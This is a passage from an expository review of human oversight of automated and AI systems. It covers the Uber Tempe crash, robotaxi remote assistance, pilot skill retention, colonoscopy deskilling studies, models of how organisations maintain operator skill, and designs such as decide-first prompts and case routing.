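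The company also had evidence that operators did not always follow the rules. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its occasional checks found that 18 had broken its phone policy, and it retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Yet in the autumn of 2017 it removed the second person from each car. That person had recorded events from the passenger seat and could also have noticed a hazard or a distracted colleague.

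The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, added a camera that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. The NTSB also recommended that Arizona require companies, before testing, to submit a plan for managing inattentive operators.

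### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Some driverless cars have nobody on board who can take over, but people in an operations centre still help them. In remote assistance, the car drives itself and sends a question to a person when its software can't determine what to do, for example whether it may cross a solid line to pass a parked lorry. That person looks at the camera images and answers the question or suggests a route. In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers and brakes over a network.

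A remote assistant could not have prevented the Tempe crash. The car did not recognise the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and someone who had to receive a request, look at an unfamiliar street and reply would have needed longer. A safety case for a remotely assisted car must therefore show that the car can handle sudden hazards by itself. The safety case can rely on the assistant only for slower problems, and only if the car can detect when it needs help, wait safely and get a correct answer soon enough.

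In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, chief executive of the robotaxi company Cruise, said that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2–4% of the time. The company reported having roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At those rates, an assistant would be busy for between 30% and 80% of a shift and could not also watch every car for mistakes. These figures do not show how often the assistants' answers were right.

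Averages also don't show what happens when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis reached many dark traffic lights, and some asked for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo said that the surge of requests created a backlog and that the delays contributed to congestion. If 20 cars share one assistant and all ask at once, and each request takes 30 seconds, the last car waits nine and a half minutes for its turn. The power cut both created the need for help and made help harder to give, as the faulty sensor did on the 737 MAX.

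Regulators have been more willing to require operator training than proof that operators perform well. California's 2018 rules for testing driverless cars required a communication link to remote operators and a training programme for them. A company can meet both requirements without showing how quickly or accurately its operators respond when several cars need help at once.

### What training can support

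The strongest argument for relying on trained operators is that practice makes their responses faster and more consistent. Airliners have a collision-avoidance alarm that tells pilots to climb or descend. In a simulator study by Chappell and colleagues (1989), pilots took between one and seven seconds to respond. In a later study, pilots had 40 seconds to prepare after an earlier warning, and they experienced the alarm several times. They typically responded in less than two seconds. A safety case can reasonably assume a prompt response to an alarm that pilots rehearse and that tells them what to do.

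Responses are much less uniform when automation does something unexpected. Dehais and colleagues (2015) tested 16 pilots from a French aerospace school in a simulator. The pilots had to speed up while descending, and the automation levelled the aircraft off to keep it from going too fast. Only seven worked out what was happening and reduced their speed, after 18 seconds on average. When the display highlighted the conflict between the pilot's settings and the automation, all the pilots responded correctly. The participants were not airline crews, but the result suggests a clear explanation can matter more than general flying ability.

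Practice on familiar failures may not be enough. Suppose crews have ten seconds to respond and take six on average. If training halves the standard deviation from 3 seconds to 1.5, the share who respond too late falls from about 9% to 0.4%. But if an unfamiliar combination of alerts raises the average to nine seconds, 25% of the trained crews will respond too late, even with the standard deviation still at 1.5 seconds.

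Routine training also covers rare failures least. If an aircraft can fail in 200 ways that need different responses, and pilots practise ten a year, they practise each one only once every 20 years. Trainers can prioritise the most dangerous known failures, but they cannot rehearse one that the manufacturer has not foreseen. Pilots also differ in how well they stay focused when warnings go off. Clint Balog, who teaches human performance in aviation at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, told the Daily Herald in 2019 that some pilots stay focused through almost any number of warnings.

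Operators who only have to watch are also more likely to miss a failure when failures are rare. Suppose a test operator misses 10% of failures when they happen once a day, but 40% when they happen once a month. Failures are then 30 times rarer, but missed failures fall only by a factor of 7.5, from three a month to 0.4. The more reliable automation is still safer, but a safety case that still assumed a 10% miss rate would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of four.

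When manufacturers cannot validate an assumption, FAA guidance recommends building in extra caution or showing that the conclusion does not depend on it. One way is to repeat the analysis with a pessimistic value of *q*. If a faulty sensor triggers MCAS once in 100,000 hours and one crew in ten fails to recover, the result is one crash per million hours, a thousand times the limit for catastrophic failures. If the software instead compares two sensors and does nothing when they disagree, both must fail in the same way to trigger MCAS. If their faults are independent, that happens about once in ten billion hours, which meets the limit even if no crew ever recovers. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors.

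## Does working with automation wear away the skill it depends on?

Evidence that operators can respond correctly usually describes their ability when a system enters service. If years of using the automation then weaken their ability to work without it (deskilling), the safety case can fail even though the machine has not changed.

Poor unaided performance can have different causes. An endoscopist who no longer recognises a flat, pale polyp has lost a skill that only practice will bring back. One who would still recognise it but looks less carefully, perhaps from a habit of waiting for the software to mark things, could recover by the next morning. A trainee who has always worked with the software may never have learned to recognise the polyp. The trainee's ability has not declined, so comparing the same people before and after would miss the problem.

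### Fewer adenomas in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct clinical evidence. Four Polish centres installed computer-aided detection (CADe) in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the software was on. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before installation with unaided ones from the three months after it. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after installation to allow for the time endoscopists needed to get used to the software.

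The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years' experience on average. Before CADe arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high as before (0.53 to 0.89).

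Omer Ahmad of University College London, who was not involved in the study, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. A change in the patients could also explain the finding, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with CADe.

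The recorded differences between the patients are too small to explain the result. Endoscopists found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points to lower the overall rate by six. The median age fell only from 62 to 59, and the share of men, who have more adenomas, rose. However, the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients, and those who came off the waiting list may have had less worrying symptoms. Even skilled endoscopists find fewer adenomas when they spend less time inspecting the bowel as they withdraw the instrument, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on this withdrawal time.

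With CADe on, the same endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients in the second period. The detection rates fit two explanations. If these patients were as likely to have adenomas as the earlier ones, the endoscopists' unaided performance had dropped by six points and CADe made up half of the loss. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, the endoscopists may have been as skilled as before, and CADe added three points to their normal performance.

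Budzyń and colleagues favour the first account. They suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of CADe because it had already affected the endoscopists whose unaided work was used for comparison. This cannot explain the whole benefit, because detection in the Veterans study also rose relative to facilities without the devices.

The fall also varied between centres. The centre with the highest initial rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, but another fell only from 21.7% to 20.9%. Without the first of these centres, the fall would have been about 4.5 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval that includes zero. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean may have contributed, since a rate that is unusually high partly by chance tends to drop anyway. The endoscopists averaged only about 42 unaided procedures each before installation and 34 after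 it, too few to show which of them had become worse.

Even if the fall was real, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. The endoscopists still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without CADe, and the number of unaided ones had fallen by only 18%, so they were still practising. Reduced effort is a more plausible explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and others in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when CADe was on.

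The endoscopists may also have redirected their effort. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who trusts the software to spot polyps may spend less time scanning each image and more time bringing hidden parts of the bowel wall into view. That could be sensible when CADe is on but harmful when it is off. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating. Sánchez likewise calls the result an early signal that does not show whether any loss lasts.

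### No clear change in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without computer-aided detection (CADe), then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and seven were inexperienced, with between 100 and 1,000.

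Inexperienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of colonoscopies before CADe was introduced and in 39.5% with it on. After CADe was removed, the rate was 36.3%, but when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between endoscopists, though not between patients, the odds of finding such a polyp were almost the same as before CADe. The experienced endoscopists' rate was 28.3% before CADe, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, with no significant change at any stage.

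| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Unaided colonoscopies | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| Timing of the later unaided colonoscopies | CADe in use on other days | CADe removed |
| What counted as a detection | any adenoma or cancer | any polyp of at least 5 mm, sized by eye |
| Experienced endoscopists, unaided | 28.4%, then 22.4% | 28.3%, then 27.2% |
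| Odds ratio, allowing for differences between endoscopists (95% CI) | 0.70 (0.55 to 0.90) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Inexperienced endoscopists, unaided | not studied | 31.9%, then 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, allowing for differences between endoscopists (95% CI) | not studied | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Norwegian interval for experienced endoscopists includes a loss of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a gap at least this wide between the two odds ratios roughly 8% of the time. The lack of a significant change in Norway is therefore weak evidence that there was no change.

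Pedersen and colleagues think timing explains the difference. The Polish endoscopists were still using CADe on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so deskilling may be a temporary effect that disappears once the software is gone. That would fit reduced effort better than lost skill. An endoscopist who waits for the software's marks on Monday may still wait for them on Tuesday, when it is off, but would probably drop the habit after a few weeks without it. An average over the whole final phase could hide a brief dip at its start.

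The choice of outcome could matter too. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to turn into cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, so any loss may have mainly involved less dangerous growths. If those growths were mostly smaller than 5 mm, the Norwegian measure would have missed a similar loss. Inexperienced endoscopists may also overestimate polyp size, which would raise their detection rate without any improvement in skill.

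The experienced Norwegians may also have relied on CADe too little to become dependent on it. It did not improve their results, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing.

Most of the inexperienced endoscopists' apparent gain of 4.4 points came from a change in who did the colonoscopies, which could be mistaken for learning. Three of the seven, whose detection rates were below the group's average from the start, did 299 colonoscopies in the first phase but only 56 in the last. The rate for the other four rose from 37.5% to 38.8%. The patients in the last phase were also older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, in which endoscopists found fewer polyps. Both differences would tend to raise the rate.

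On average, 17 months separated the inexperienced group's first-phase and last-phase colonoscopies. These endoscopists might have improved over that time without CADe, so an unchanged rate could mean that a loss of skill cancelled out ordinary learning. Neither study had a group of endoscopists who never used CADe, which would have shown how rates change over the same months without it.

A third study covers a longer period but has the same weakness. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that Okumura and others followed 53 endoscopists through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. In procedures without CADe, endoscopists who started with adenoma detection rates of at least 25% continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. This makes a large and lasting loss of skill less likely, but Pedersen and colleagues note that endoscopists can gain skill over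 three years for reasons unrelated to CADe.

### Trainees who never learn without it

Experienced endoscopists learned to find polyps before CADe existed, so their results cannot show what happens to people who learn with it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that users of AI agents may never develop the basic skills they would need to become experts and to take over when the automation fails. Colonoscopy trainees might similarly learn to look for the software's marks instead of polyps.

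The evidence from colonoscopy so far points against a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with computer-aided detection (CADe) and three who had trained without it. All six had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies in training. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training, those who had trained with CADe found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found sessile lesions, which are flatter and easier to miss, in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1%.

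One possible reason is that CADe gives trainees immediate feedback. A trainee who overlooks a polyp sees the software mark it and can learn what it looks like. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that trainees also learned from the frequent alerts to examine the bowel more thoroughly. Those trained with CADe had a median withdrawal time of 9 minutes, compared with 8 for the others, although the records lacked this time for 38% of patients. Some of their advantage may therefore have come from more careful inspection rather than better recognition.

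The difference is less certain than a sample of six thousand patients suggests, because it comes from only six endoscopists, who were not randomly assigned to a type of training. If endoscopists' true detection rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, two randomly chosen groups of three with identical training will differ by at least this much about one time in five. The result also doesn't show what would happen if trainees had less supervision or the software did more of the job.

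The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, so they were not beginners. CADe raised their detection rate while it was on, but they showed no measurable improvement without it afterwards, although Pedersen and colleagues had expected one. Using the software apparently did not teach them to find more polyps themselves.

How people use a tool may affect whether they learn from it. Gan and Gan cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which AI assistance affected how well people learned to use a programming library, and the results differed by how they interacted with the AI. Trainees who commit to an answer before seeing the software's get practice they would miss by waiting for it.

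### Which flying skills fade

Bainbridge expected operators to lose both physical skill and working knowledge when they stopped using them. In aviation, pilots seem to lose the knowledge faster. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills lasted well, but they became significantly worse at tasks such as recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations.

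Airline pilots still fly, but they hand over parts of the job to automation and supervise it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how well pilots keep their skills under these conditions, using 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours each. Only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make) switched off. None practised navigating with older radio equipment instead of the flight computer.

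The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact. During arrivals, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 10% of cases when flying by hand and 2% with the autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had more trouble abandoning a landing and climbing away, a busy manoeuvre in which speed errors reached 38% in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

The pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and deciding on the next navigational step. When they navigated without the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. The experimenters also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then introduced faults, including a blockage that made every airspeed reading wrong. Pilots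 had difficulty recognising such failures, which they would need to do if ice blocked an airliner's speed sensors.

About every two minutes, the experimenters asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts had wandered from the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was on and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots' performance on the mental tasks was related to how often their thoughts wandered when they used automation. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. But the study had only 16 pilots. It also didn't experimentally vary how closely they followed the automation, so weaker skills could also make it harder for pilots to stay engaged.

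These pilots knew the experimenters were watching them, so reduced effort is a less likely explanation than it was for the Polish endoscopists. However, Casner and colleagues had no test results from before the pilots began using automation. They inferred a loss of skill from the pilots' training, since all 16 said they had once had considerable practice navigating by radio equipment.

Other studies found more decline in hand-flying itself. In simulator tests by Ebbatson and colleagues (2010), airline pilots' manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann also found that recent practice mattered more than total experience or time since flight school. These findings are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only errors larger than 10 knots or 300 feet and so could have missed a moderate loss of precision. Pilots who fly well by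 hand may choose to do it more often, which could also explain the link with recent practice.

### Why an organisation might let skill decline

Gan and Gan model how an organisation decides how much operator practice to pay for. In their model, people and an automated checker look for errors in the same work. The checker is sometimes unavailable, and people then have to find the errors themselves.

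The model measures how well people and checker together tell faulty work from sound work by the square of discriminability:

*d′*² = baseline + skill + checker

The baseline of 0.25 represents what people without special training can detect. The checker contributes 2.25, 6.25 or 16, depending on how good it is, and zero during an outage. The organisation rejects 5% of sound work in every case.

A better checker makes skill less valuable as long as the checker is working. With the weakest checker, an organisation that raised its people's skill from 0.48 to 5.12 would catch 87% of errors instead of 53%. With the best checker, the same increase would raise detection only from 99.3% to 99.9%.

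Skill also costs money to maintain. In each period, 15% of it fades, and the organisation has to replace the loss through training or by letting people do some of the work by hand, which is slower. The organisation pays for skill until a little more would cost more than the harm it would prevent from missed errors, both in normal operation and in outages. With a better checker, it reaches that point at a lower level of skill. The table shows the result after the checker has worked without interruption for a long time.

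| Checker | Skill kept | Detection with checker working | Detection at start of outage | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker stops routine practice and keeps only a little training. When the checker fails, the organisation's staff catch 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people without special training would catch. The organisation starts rebuilding skill immediately and almost closes the gap within ten periods, but by then many errors have got through.

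This organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from the errors it misses. Over the long run, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker, but during outages it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. The better checker is the right choice for reducing errors overall, but it should not be the basis for a safety case that relies on people to cope when it fails. An organisation that bears only part of the harm has even less reason to preserve skill. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors at the start of an outage, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it.

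An organisation cannot rely on retraining people after a failure if the training takes time to work, because their skill may fall below the required level first. Suppose skill fades by 10% per period and new training has no effect until four periods after the outage begins. To stay above the required level until then, the organisation must start with 1.37 times that level of skill (1/0.9³).

All of these figures are calculated, not observed. Gan and Gan chose the costs and the rate of skill loss for illustration, and a "period" could be a week or a year. They also assumed that the checker is unavailable 20% of the time, far more often than many real systems fail. The 21.5% does not describe any real organisation, but the finding that a better checker weakens the incentive to maintain skill holds for a wider range of values.

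The result also depends on people and the checker supplying independent evidence that can be added together. In the chest X-ray experiments, radiologists and AI drew largely on the same image, so their evidence overlapped. Skill that duplicates the checker's evidence adds even less while the checker is working, which would strengthen the incentive to let the skill decline. A tool whose output only an expert can interpret could instead make skill more valuable.

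The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed. If the checker fails silently, nobody starts retraining and people may go on trusting it, so detection could stay low for much longer. The model leaves out automation bias and wandering attention. It also treats skill as a single quantity that fades at one rate, whereas the pilots' hand-flying held up better than their ability to navigate or recognise a failed instrument.

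Gan and Gan cite the Polish study as the closest clinical evidence, but accept that it does not isolate their mechanism. CADe was off on some days during the trial, so the centres still supported unaided practice, whereas the organisation in the model stops paying for it. The Norwegian endoscopists came closer to that situation by using CADe throughout the middle phase, and the experienced group showed no clear loss afterwards. But that phase lasted only months, while an endoscopist who starts work today could work for decades with the software always on.

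## Can training, selection or design make up for weak oversight?

If operators lose skill, stop paying attention or follow bad advice, an organisation can retrain them or select better ones. But some researchers argue that oversight fails mainly because of the system's design, the workload and the operator's lack of authority, so a better operator in the same job would fail too.

### The case for fixing the design first

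Chiodo and colleagues sort the causes of failed oversight into five categories: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. They found failures in every category in the Uber crash in Tempe, yet legal liability fell on the operator and not on Uber. They use Elish's (2019) term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who absorbs the blame while the faulty system can stay in use.

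The mathematical model behind their argument treats the operator as a fixed function that returns an answer to each query from the machine. Since the operator's ability doesn't change, any difference in results must come from how the machine uses it. For example, a driver could accept or reject a single route from a route planner, or answer questions about speed, fuel stops and other preferences before the planner chooses one. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million routes (2²⁰), far too many to list. The same driver would probably get a better route by answering the questions.

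This account predicts that different designs would fail in different ways even if all operators were equally skilled. Operators who can only stop the machine would be prone to tiredness, automation bias and reluctance to halt it. Operators who give a single final answer would depend heavily on a clear display and enough time. Operators who work back and forth with the machine would be able to correct more, but unclear roles could cause new errors, and investigators would struggle to trace who made them. Chiodo and colleagues drew their categories from consultations with start-ups and from existing research, and did not test these predictions experimentally.

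The framework by Gaube and colleagues leads to predictions that are easier to check. Under this framework, overseers need access to signs of a fault and the ability to notice and interpret them. They also need permission to intervene, the expertise and willingness to do so, and an intervention that is feasible in the time available. For example, two hospitals might have equally skilled radiologists. One tells them which scans the AI often gets wrong and lets them suspend it. The other gives them no such information and rewards them for approving scans quickly. The framework predicts that the first hospital will catch more errors. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance.

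Workload alone can limit how many errors an overseer catches. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. If a proper check takes 40 seconds, even a perfect overseer can check only 30 answers, and will catch about 37% of the errors if they are spread evenly. Better grading skill can raise that figure only if it makes checks faster, but knowing where the AI tends to go wrong can also raise it by directing checks to those answers. Participants preferred approaches that used such knowledge or concentrated on borderline cases.

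Operators' skill matters as well as design. In the breast-imaging experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, all the residents saw the same kinds of case and advice in the same format, but the advanced residents resisted wrong advice far better than the early-stage ones. In the flight simulator study by Dehais and colleagues, however, a clearer display was enough for every pilot to respond correctly. An organisation therefore has to find out whether skill or design is limiting its own operators.

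The design-first view also concerns who should fix oversight. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this work now falls almost entirely on the users of AI agents, who have almost none of the tools they need. They want developers to build in pauses at important steps and employers to rotate overseers before they tire.

### Warnings and experience of failure

Training can tell operators that automation fails or let them see failures for themselves. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared the two approaches. The researchers recruited 24 engineering students, one later excluded, to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

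The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenters told them afterwards how well they had detected faults. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly throughout training.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. About 8 of the 10 students who had only received a warning (80%) overlooked that fault, compared with about 2 of the 11 who had experienced failures (18%). With groups this small, the size of the benefit is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. The second group also opened about a third more readings per minute while no alarm was on.

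When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the two groups overlooked it at similar rates (22% and 18%). The warned group had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the other group had learned in training. Failure training may therefore help most with the first failure an operator meets at work, which is still a large benefit if that failure could kill someone.

The training did not reduce commission errors. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. The students had learned that the alarm could fail, but not that the diagnosis could be wrong. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did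 not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. By the same logic, radiologists who practise only on an AI's false alarms may be no better prepared for a cancer it misses.

About 80% of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. The other 20% had opened them all and still followed it, so more checking would not have helped them. Failure training seems to work mainly by directing attention, which fits the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training does not fully prevent automation bias. The test came straight after the training, so it does not show how long the effect lasts. Bahner and colleagues did not report whether the more suspicious students made more needless repairs.

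### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which are prompts that interrupt automatic acceptance of the AI's advice, for instance by making operators record their own answer before they see the AI's. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. Buçinca and others (2021) found that such prompts reduced over-reliance on AI advice more than explanations did. But people often found the most effective prompts frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

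Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of forcing prompt failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. It also cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. That condition holds when software highlights a suspected bleed, because the radiologist can look straight at it, but not when the software gives an all-clear, which the radiologist can verify only by searching the whole scan.

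Requiring people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's may also make them less willing to change it. The people in Berger and colleagues' data already tended to keep their first answer whether or not the AI was right. If a decide-first rule only strengthens this tendency, it makes people less likely to accept the AI's advice overall (a change in criterion) without making them better at telling good advice from bad (discriminability).

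In a hypothetical hospital, the AI errs on 50 of every 1,000 scans. When radiologists decide before seeing the AI's answer, the share of its errors they catch rises from 40% to 60%, so they catch ten more. If they also override another 1% of the AI's 950 correct answers, they add 9.5 errors, which cancels almost all of the benefit.

Deciding first also takes time. If it adds 30 seconds per scan and causes no extra overrides, radiologists spend 50 minutes for each additional error caught. With an AI that errs on only 1% of scans, this rises to more than four hours. The hospital might still find this worthwhile for scans where missing a disease would be especially harmful. A driver with two seconds to react cannot use the method.

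Deciding first also makes radiologists practise reading without help and gives the hospital a record of how accurate they are on their own. These figures don't include either benefit.

Software can also vary what it shows the operator. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, cite work by Bondi and others (2022) in which people performed better when the software told them that the AI had passed them a case but hid its prediction. Software could instead display a higher or lower confidence than the AI has. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, based on real people's responses, this raised accuracy at recognising sarcasm from 72.2% to 73.3%, still below the 77.6% that the AI scored alone. It also deceives the operator, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge the risk of manipulation.

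### Choosing who reads each case

An organisation can avoid some of these problems by deciding case by case whether to involve an operator. Gao and colleagues tested this with part of the data from Collab-CXR, the chest X-ray experiments. For each X-ray, their program chose between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI help. It used the image and the AI's prediction to estimate which option would come closest to the expert panel's verdict.

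They considered two findings, airspace opacity (a hazy area in the lung) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (an abnormal heart or central chest). The score is 1 minus the distance between the stated probability and the verdict, so a reader who gives a 70% probability to a finding that is present scores 0.7. Each consultation with a radiologist deducts a fixed number of points. If the deduction is 0.02, asking a radiologist is worthwhile only if it brings the probability at least two percentage points closer to the verdict.

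The table gives the average score after this cost on 65 X-rays that the program had not seen. The column for one option per finding shows the result of choosing the better of the AI alone or a radiologist with AI help, separately for each finding. This column follows from Gao and colleagues' published scores but is not one of their own results.

| Cost of asking a radiologist | One option for everything | One option per finding | Choice for each X-ray | Opacity cases sent to a radiologist | Cardiomediastinal cases sent to a radiologist |
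|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.757 | 0.770 | 0.782 | 94% | 78% |
| 0.02 | 0.737 | 0.760 | 0.765 | 54% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 0.733 | 0.745 | 0.742 | 8% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0% | 0% |

Routing each X-ray separately beat the best single policy whenever a radiologist's time was free or fairly cheap. But much of the gain came from treating the two findings differently, which needs no sophisticated program. At a cost of 0.02, a simple rule that uses one option for each finding achieved about four-fifths of the improvement, and at 0.05 it did slightly better than routing. The comparison favours the simple rule, because its options were chosen using the test results. With only 65 X-rays, the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

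The program has no information about which radiologist will read the X-ray, so it cannot send difficult cases to the best reader. Gao and colleagues outlined how to extend their theory to several experts but did not test the extension on radiologists. In Yu and colleagues' study, experience and specialisation did not predict who gained from AI help, so a hospital that wanted to select readers would need to measure their performance.

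When the AI handles a case alone, the operator's skill, judgement and attention no longer affect the result, and nobody can catch an error. The program also relies on future X-rays and radiologists resembling those in its data. A new scanner or an update to the AI could make the program's choices worse without warning. Somebody therefore has to monitor results across many cases, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. For example, the hospital could send a random sample of the AI's cases to radiologists who do not see its answers.

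### Why counting practice is not enough

Some regulators try to preserve operators' skill by requiring recent practice. The US federal regulation *§ 55.53 Conditions of licenses* (eCFR) requires nuclear power reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter. Those who work less must complete 40 hours under supervision before they can resume. *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* (eCFR) lets airline pilots perform the three take-offs and landings they need every 90 days in an approved simulator.

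These rules ensure that operators have some contact with the job, but not that they practise detecting errors. Seven 8-hour shifts per quarter add up to 224 hours a year, about 2.6% of the time a reactor could be running. If a particular fault happens once a year at a random moment, an operator who works the minimum will be on shift for it about once every 39 years. The shifts keep the operator familiar with a plant working normally. Partly for this reason, reactor operators also rehearse specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary, as Gan and Gan point out.

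In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not know how much airline pilots practised manual flying. Auditors visited nine randomly selected US airlines for the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). Only two of them analysed how often their pilots used the autopilot. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide data to confirm it. Two airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers said its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

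Better records would have been useful, since recent flying practice is linked to better manual flying, but they would not show whether a pilot meets the required standard. The audit cites a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study in which 80% of 30 airline pilots said that they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When the pilots flew with only basic instruments, their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the 4 required by the FAA's standard. Pilots' tests at work may not reveal such weaknesses. One examiner told the auditors that most pilots switch on the autopilot as soon as they can during an evaluation, to reduce the chance of a mistake.

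Manual flying is also a different skill from noticing that the automation has gone wrong. An NTSB study in 1994 found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents, but only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans in the audit specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess monitoring beyond listening to what pilots call out to each other. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, experts had suggested more direct tests, such as checking whether pilots notice a changed autopilot setting or a deviation from the flight path. The FAA agreed to define pilots' monitoring duties but rejected metrics as a basis for training.

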